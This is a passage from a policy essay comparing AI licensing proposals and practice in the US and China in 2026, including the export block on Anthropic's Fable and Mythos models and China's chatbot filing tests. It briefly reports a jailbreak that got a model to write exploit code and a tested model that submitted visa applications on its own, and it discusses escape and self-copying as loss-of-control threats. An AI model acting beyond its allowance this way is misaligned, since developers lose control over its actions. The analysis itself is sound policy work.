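Any government examiner would have trouble hiring experts, because most American civil servants earn less than about $200,000 a year and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Government funding can also lapse, as it did for much of the federal government for 43 days in late 2025. A shutdown would halt every release if models needed approval, or allow models to go on sale unexamined if they could be sold once a deadline passed.

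The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one legislative blueprint, discusses the second arrangement. It says the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity", because developers could release a model if CAISI, the federal evaluator, ran late. Suppose five companies each submit five models a year, and a team of ten examiners needs six weeks per model. A team working 46 weeks a year finishes between seven and eight reviews, so CAISI needs four teams to review all 25 models. With three teams, it finishes 23 reviews, and two models a year go on sale unexamined. A government that preferred lax review could easily decline to fund the fourth team's ten salaries.

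### The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills

Hashim and colleagues compare three current bills that would each create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests | Who decides whether a model is acceptable | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | The regulator, before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
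| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards; no approval needed for release | The government; in the July text, the Commerce Secretary by emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, which sets the standards | The Commerce Secretary |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. Under the other two, a model may go on sale unless it breaks a standard or an official intervenes, so the developer benefits when officials hesitate.

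*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the June discussion draft. Under that version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days and could continue only on a new finding. If the secretary missed a deadline, the developer could use the model again. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would bear the burden of proof, and then go to federal court. A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per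 day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it as algorithms improved. This is the reverse of the safeguard suggested earlier for a ban.

Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. The clearest change is that the bill now leaves stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators had also wanted to override state laws. The legal scholar Charlie Bullock had called the June draft the best federal framework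 yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it traded away state rules (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The change may have lost the bill some support, since Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The revised bill still includes private verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should "show they’ve done their homework" before wide use. Government evaluators would test each model before the company's own staff used it and again before release. They could see things, such as a failed internal test, that an outside laboratory with a finished copy of the model never would. But an evaluator who spends years in a company's offices may adopt the company's views or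 hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though they would know each company less well.

CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An official can easily check a limit on inputs by comparing this year's training compute with last year's. A limit on capabilities addresses the danger more directly, but a company could break it by accident, and the regulator would then have to decide what to do with the finished model.

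The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, it would fall almost fivefold before testing began.

In October, Anthropic pitched Congress a draft AI safety bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc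 (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised changes after the criticism.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training as well as release. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply automatically, even if the regulator were slow or unwilling to act, although someone would have to define "much stronger".

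### An independent agency

An independent agency has several heads whom the president is not supposed to dismiss over policy. In a one-page framework in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license AI. Sanders and Casar instead chose a cabinet department for their ban.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is probably the nearest American model. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. At most three may belong to one party, and their five-year terms end in different years. Fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its budget, which protects it somewhat from budget fights. This arrangement would be riskier in AI, where a handful of companies would pay nearly all the fees.

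Commissioners' legal protection from removal is weaker than it looks. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025, and American courts have in recent years widened the president's power to remove such officials. A president can also leave seats empty until the commission has fewer than the three members it needs to act. Under an AI licensing law, a commission in that position could not approve new licenses, which is the safer failure for a ban, but it also could not revoke a license that had turned out to be a mistake.

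Some people object to any strong licensing authority because it concentrates power in the state. A government that can keep a company's main product off the market can ask for favors in exchange for approval, such as access to users' data or friendlier answers about the president. The usual protections are written reasons, hearings, court review and reports to Congress, and the July FRONTIER text had all of these. It also made the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. Each protection slows the response when the danger is real. A reasonable compromise is to let officials stop a model immediately and make them justify the order afterwards, because a wrongly blocked company can be compensated, but a released model may be impossible to recall.

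All of these protections depend on courts and officials who can rule against the government, and in some countries they cannot. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and the party leads the courts too. Even if a treaty required every member to set up an "independent" licensing authority, a Chinese license would still be a political decision. Party control lets China quickly enforce a ban its leadership wants, since no company could delay it in court, but it gives other countries no assurance if the leadership changes its mind. China would probably regard a license from a US Commerce Secretary as political too. Treaty partners would therefore do better to check chips and training runs themselves than to rely on each other's licenses.

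### Private verifiers

A private verifier can match industry salaries and hire faster than a government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private verification, argues in a press release reposted by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. He wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Under the July FRONTIER text, a firm applying for a verifier's license would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep its methods current. It would lose the license if its methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the license by proving that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This is a good incentive because it rewards verifiers for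 documenting problems.

The threat of losing a license does less to deter carelessness about catastrophes, because they are too rare to reveal a careless verifier in time. Losing a client is a more immediate worry, since with about five frontier companies, a verifier might have two clients and could lose half its income by angering one. Developers would choose their own verifiers, so they could also shop around. If five verifiers each had an independent 80 percent chance of rejecting a borderline model, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Anthropic's October draft would have let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for passing a model, but an evaluator that failed one could still expect to lose next year's contract. The authority could prevent both shopping around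 and the pressure to keep clients by collecting the fees itself and assigning verifiers by lot.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry because there are so few companies to examine. That seems right for frontier models today. Private verifiers would make more sense if the licensing threshold fell far enough to cover hundreds of developers.

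One body may write the standard while another tests against it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. Under the July FRONTIER text, verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is the loosest of the standards compared earlier, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model met it. American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private firms, so an official would probably have to make the final decision on a license. A developer who was refused could then appeal in the ordinary way.

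The tech industry group NetChoice objects that audits could expose trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reports. Verifiers with several clients do create that risk. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee may know what the company left out of the verifier's files, so a private system needs a way to report violations even more than a system with officials on site does.

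A state may act before the federal government does. In Massachusetts, the state Senate voted in July for a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check the strongest models for catastrophic risks. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version lacks this provision and that the two chambers have until January 5 to agree. The July FRONTIER text would have barred such a law.

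### Does licensing protect the companies that already have licenses?

Large companies have asked for licensing before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once called for licenses for powerful frontier models, and critics suspected the company of wanting to keep out competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture".

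The suspicion is economically sound, because an application would cost a small company as much as a large one. A $20 million application would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion development budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Sponsors of the July FRONTIER bill addressed this by tying duties to spending, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier, so a start-up with $3 billion to spend could train a dangerous model without one.

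A compute threshold handles this better because it is based on the system instead of the company's finances. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its full speed, 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $110 million. A company that can afford that can probably afford an application too. The same calculation gives about $11,000 at the MIRI treaty's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, so a $20 million application would end all work at that scale outside the largest companies. The entrenchment objection is therefore weak against a license for frontier models but strong against one that also covers university projects, unless the authority makes small applications cheap or pays for the testing itself.

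Two other features protect incumbents regardless of cost. Under the July FRONTIER text, developers were to build widely accepted industry practices into their safety frameworks, and the largest companies have the most influence over what the industry accepts. Limiting the number of licenses to keep total risk down, as an earlier calculation suggested the authority should, also makes existing licenses valuable and gives their holders a reason to defend them. The authority could make every license expire after a year or two and let newcomers compete for it on safety. Regulators in other industries were later captured, which is another reason to plan for this from the start.

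### Moving the work abroad

Companies may also respond to licensing by moving abroad, but how much they gain depends on what needs a license. If the law requires a license for release, a company that moves still needs approval to sell to Americans. The July FRONTIER definitions work this way, since they cover any developer operating in American commerce. Moving would help a company avoid a license for training or for use by its own staff, because both can happen entirely abroad.

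A ban has to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, which is difficult for an American licensing body when developers can work abroad. A large laboratory can't relocate quickly, because it needs tens of thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and staff willing to move, and the United States controls exports of the best chips. But a new company could start elsewhere. Foreign developers can also publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, after which refusing the model an American license achieves little.

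### An international body and its exceptions

In the MIRI draft, a technical body would run the inspections and could authorize exceptions to the limits on training. A developer of a large protein model, for example, would have to persuade this body that the model was safe and narrow. An executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would oversee the technical body.

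A council with two members and no tiebreaker can grant an exception only if both agree, which suits a ban. The danger is that Washington accepts a doubtful Chinese model in return for approval of an American one. Publishing the technical staff's advice before the council acts would make such trades easier to spot. Countries outside the council would have no vote on their own companies' requests, which may deter some of them from joining. Either member could also cripple the body by withholding money, because no other contributor could easily make up the shortfall. A developer whose request failed would have few places to appeal, since international courts mostly hear cases between governments. ControlAI's plan includes an international AI tribunal partly for this reason.

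Arms control offers a useful precedent for missed deadlines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the treaty's executive council has 12 hours to stop it by a three-quarters majority. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. An AI treaty could use the same rule for inspections but deny any exception that wasn't approved in time, so that inaction always led to the more cautious result.

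The largest proposed exception is for a single laboratory. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would stay under a cap on compute. ControlAI, which Miotti founded, kept the idea in *A Narrow Path*. Supporters argue that countries will accept a cap more readily if they share in what the laboratory achieves, and that safety researchers need strong models to study. A single laboratory would also have no competitor to race against.

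Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected such exceptions in *Time* in 2023, writing that a moratorium on large training runs should have none, "including for governments or militaries". If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which countries run the laboratory. The laboratory would also gather the most dangerous models and the best researchers in one place for spies to target, and any efficient training method that leaked would weaken the cap for everyone else. Its member governments would both apply for the license and decide whether to grant it.

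Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares the laboratory with. Suppose each of five competing companies had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one careful international laboratory had a 3 percent chance. The laboratory would reduce the total risk from 41 percent to 3 percent if the alternative were a race, but raise it from almost nothing to 3 percent if the alternative were a ban that worked. Someone who doubts that governments would keep a complete ban for decades has a reason to accept the laboratory, but could still insist that it start with models no stronger than existing ones and that outside inspectors approve each increase.

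## Approval of AI models in practice in the United States and China

China has required official approval for public chatbots since 2023. The United States has no such law, though bills before Congress would create one. But in the summer of 2026, American officials blocked two finished models, delayed a third and negotiated the terms on which all three reached customers. Both governments had to decide whether a company could sell a model it had already built, although neither was enforcing a ban on superintelligence.

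### The American sequence, June to December 2026

The American system grew out of concern about hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners.

| Date | Step | Legal power | Standard | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | The president's general authority; developers take part voluntarily | Classified test of hacking ability | The order, but not the test |
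| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Unstated | Nothing |
| June 26 | Limited preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | None; officials made a request | Unstated | No criteria |
| June 26 and 30 | Return of Mythos 5 to some users, then of both models | The same export powers | "Appropriate safeguards", plus promises from Anthropic | A post on X; reporters obtained the letters |
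| July 8 | Reported go-ahead for GPT-5.6 | None known | Unstated | No criteria |
| August | Framework for testing frontier models | Executive Order 14409 | Unknown | Nothing |
| December 3 | Deadlines for hiring auditors | None; companies made a pledge | No pass mark | The list of commitments |

In the June 2 order, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and would choose early users together with officials.

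Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that disagreed with a designation could not use the order to appeal. Because the threshold is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. A model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition.

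### The June 12 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

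A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for certain exports. It has often used such "is informed" letters for chips going to China, but had never used one this broadly. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff.

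The Act also exempts the department from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's decision in court. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain the decision. They asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what would end the restriction and who would decide. A licensing statute would normally specify at least the last two in advance.

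Anthropic later gave its own account of the evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

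Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others outside the company gave it some support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the block. The government may have had evidence that it did not share.

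Anthropic also objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. This is a fair warning for anyone drafting an approval standard, since officials who never write down their requirement can ban all frontier releases without intending to.

### How Anthropic's models returned

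The models came back in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", apparently the risk of the model reaching people who should not have it, and that Lutnick had determined that safeguards were appropriate. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. That makes sense only if officials cared more about who used a model than about what it would refuse to do. Semafor also reported an American concern unrelated to jailbreaks, that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China.

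On June 30, Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The block had lasted 18 days. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, so Anthropic in effect had a conditional license that officials could revoke.

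Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers considered even the old safeguards strong, it is hard to say what an applicant should learn from the case. Lutnick's public explanation was even broader: he wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

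### GPT-5.6 and the request that OpenAI accepted

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected them to approve each customer.

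The preview began on June 26 with about 20 approved customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The process took 12 days from the start of the preview to the reported go-ahead, or about six weeks counting the earlier meetings. That is fast for a licensing system, but officials did not publish any test that the model had passed.

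### The unpublished framework and the auditors

The administration finished the framework that Trump had ordered in August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

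The next step was a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Trump previewed it on September 29, before releasing its text, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted questions about enforcement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, now follows up on the agreement. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

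The six companies have since agreed to deadlines for their pledges, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check.

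### Is this licensing?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. It argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress passed no statute creating such a system, and there are no published criteria. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy, which would allow a president to favor one company over another, or to give one political party's national committee a new model before an election and refuse it to the other.

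The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models, which makes the suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic plausible, though unproven. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors one of the bills before Congress, summed up the complaint as "No law. No process. No oversight."

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC story, also cites an unnamed person who said companies would need explicit approval for their early partners in future.

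The official's position is correct about the executive order, since a developer that ignores the order breaks no law. It does not fit June 12, when the Commerce Department imposed a literal license requirement, nor does it describe OpenAI's situation two weeks later very well. OpenAI disliked the request but complied, having just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. When officials hesitated, the model's release was delayed, as it would be under a license requirement. With a statutory license, however, the company could have pointed to a deadline, a written standard or a court.

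The independence of the testers is also in doubt. The center that tested Fable's safeguards is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### China's filing system

China's system is based on published regulations. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect that August. A company that offers the mainland public a service able to influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment, file the service with the regulator, and wait for officials to accept the filing. In practice, these requirements cover almost every public chatbot.

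A technical document of February 2024 sets out the assessment, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same approach. The company, or a laboratory it hires, writes banks of test questions covering 31 risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion of state power and harm to national unity. Others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The main pass marks are:

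- On at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- On at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- On at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

The last mark stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything about China. People also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 98 percent must be acceptable.

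Officials then run their own tests, with questions they do not publish. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a team from the regulator had visited one company's office to test its model. The model failed the first time, and the company had to ask its peers what had gone wrong, even though the system has written pass marks. The model passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

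The regulator publishes the names of approved services, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the start of 2026. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model can usually complete a simpler registration with a local office, so officials do not repeat the full assessment for every product.

The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. A Chinese company that sells only abroad does not have to file either.

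### The two systems compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Formally nobody; in practice, developers of the strongest models | Public services that could influence opinion, whatever the model's strength |
| Main concern | Hacking | Content |
| Criteria | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | Published pass marks, plus officials' unpublished questions |
| Speed | 12 days for GPT-5.6, after a month of meetings | Often several months |
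| Transparency | Company statements and letters that reporters obtained | A public list of approvals, but no published reasons for refusals |
| What falls outside | Training, models weak at hacking, and foreign models that anyone can download | Research, internal use and services sold only abroad |

The contrast in criteria fits the argument that detailed rules are more worthwhile than broad standards when officials will apply them often. China handles hundreds of applications a year, enough to justify the work of writing numerical tests. American officials have judged a handful of models, each one separately. But the low caseload does not explain why they kept their standard secret. A government can publish a broad principle and the reasons for each decision without helping hackers.

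Both systems also lack control over models released abroad. On July 17, nine days after the go-ahead for GPT-5.6, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. American officials had no say in its release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the model "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. Kimi K3 is also some evidence against the claim that any approval requirement ruins an industry, since China has had one for three years. That evidence is weak, though, because China's requirement does not cover research.

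### Lessons for loss-of-control risk

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, which can happen while they are still testing it. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the SI Force took its first action after a small incident of this kind, in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the incident, because Anthropic had not released the model. China's rules would not have covered it either, because they exempt internal use.

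The American test is somewhat more relevant to this danger than the Chinese ones because it measures hacking ability, and an AI system would probably need to break into other computers to escape. China's tests measure a chatbot's answers to questions. A model could refuse every forbidden political topic and still copy itself to another machine when running as an agent. Under the 2024 technical document, companies should be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but the document sets no test or pass mark for these abilities.

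China's pass marks would also be far too loose for a catastrophic risk. A chatbot can pass while answering one in 20 of the questions it should refuse, and a worse one can pass by luck. A model with a true refusal rate of 93 percent, below the required 95 percent, has roughly a 10 percent chance of refusing at least 285 of 300 randomly chosen questions, and about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. These error rates may be acceptable for embarrassing answers, because the regulator can order corrections later.

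The American remedies also do not carry over well to dangers from the model itself, because they address only attackers outside the company. Limiting GPT-5.6 to 20 customers made it harder for criminals to obtain, and Fable's new classifier blocked a particular trick that a user might try. If the danger comes from the model, officials would need to know what it can access on the developer's own network, who is monitoring it and whether anyone can shut it down.

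The two cases are more encouraging about enforcement. The Commerce Department cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a model within hours, and Anthropic complied while publicly disagreeing. China's regulator has shown that an agency can process hundreds of applications a year. But a ban on superintelligence would require a government to permanently refuse a leading model from one of its own companies, and there is no public record of either government doing so.

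American officials have begun to consider risks other than hacking. On October 15, the SI Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days to do its work, so it would finish in mid-February 2027.

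## How approval standards weakened for drugs, devices, aircraft and food additives

A licensing system under a superintelligence ban would have to keep refusing dangerous applications for as long as the ban lasted, perhaps for decades. Regulators of drugs, medical devices, aircraft and reactors have licensed dangerous products for decades, and in several cases they came to demand less from applicants although nobody had shown that the products were safer. Lawmakers sometimes openly weakened the standard, but more often its wording stayed the same while officials accepted weaker evidence.

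### Deadlines for reviewing drugs

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients therefore got useful new drugs more than a year sooner.

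In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals had bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

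If companies withdrew 2 percent of the other drugs, odds 5.5 times as high would mean they withdrew about 10 percent of the last-minute ones. The estimate was imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, which on the same assumption means companies withdrew between just under 3 percent and 36 percent of the last-minute drugs.

FDA staff replied in a letter to the journal that the study contained errors about some drugs, and that they found no significant difference using the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and said the association remained. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The bunching is good evidence that deadlines affected the timing of decisions, but it is harder to show that they affected the outcomes, because difficult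 applications take the longest and many would have reached the deadline anyway.

A deadline tends to favor the applicant unless the law requires officials to refuse when doubts remain. An official can meet the deadline by approving or refusing, but a refusal needs reasons that will survive an appeal, while an approval ends the dispute even if the official still has doubts.

Congress and the FDA have also created several faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of products used at least one special designation or expedited route. It also found that since 1992, more than one in ten new drugs have won approval on a surrogate endpoint, such as a tumor shrinking, instead of proof that patients live longer or feel better. This lower standard of evidence began as an exception, though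 it can be a sensible trade for people with a fatal disease.

### Medical devices that resemble earlier devices

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the American market through the 510(k) process. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and usually does not have to run a clinical trial. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence shows at most that the new device adds no new hazards and works as well as the old one, so the new device may be dangerous if the predicate was.

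Surgical mesh is the best-known example. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a sling that Boston Scientific made to treat urinary incontinence. In 1998 it cleared a Johnson & Johnson sling as equivalent to ProteGen. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen in 1999 because it was eroding through patients' tissue, but Johnson & Johnson's sling stayed on sale, and other devices were cleared as equivalent to it. Carl Heneghan and colleagues (2017) traced 61 mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse back to two ancestors, one of which was ProteGen.

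These chains of predicates are hard for an outsider to check. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* had to examine 771 links among 477 devices to trace the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, and some chains could not be followed further because the summaries did not name the predicate. The study of predicate creep cites an estimate that 4.3 percent of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

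A chain of comparisons can weaken a standard even if every comparison is reasonable. Suppose each new device may cause 5 percent more complications than its predicate without reviewers noticing. After 15 generations, the complication rate would be

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

times the original, although nobody ever approved a device that was noticeably worse than the one before. Companies can also cite several predicates at once, taking the material from one and the shape from another, and so obtain clearance for a combination that no one has tried.

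The FDA moved mesh products for prolapse into its highest risk class in 2016. In 2019, 20 years after the ProteGen recall, it ordered the last ones used for vaginal repair off the market.

AI developers would find this route attractive because each model closely resembles the last. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 would have let a developer exempt a model by comparing it with another exempt one. An authority could prevent standards from drifting by comparing every applicant with the same fixed reference model, and by reopening later approvals when an earlier model in the chain turns out to be dangerous.

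### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

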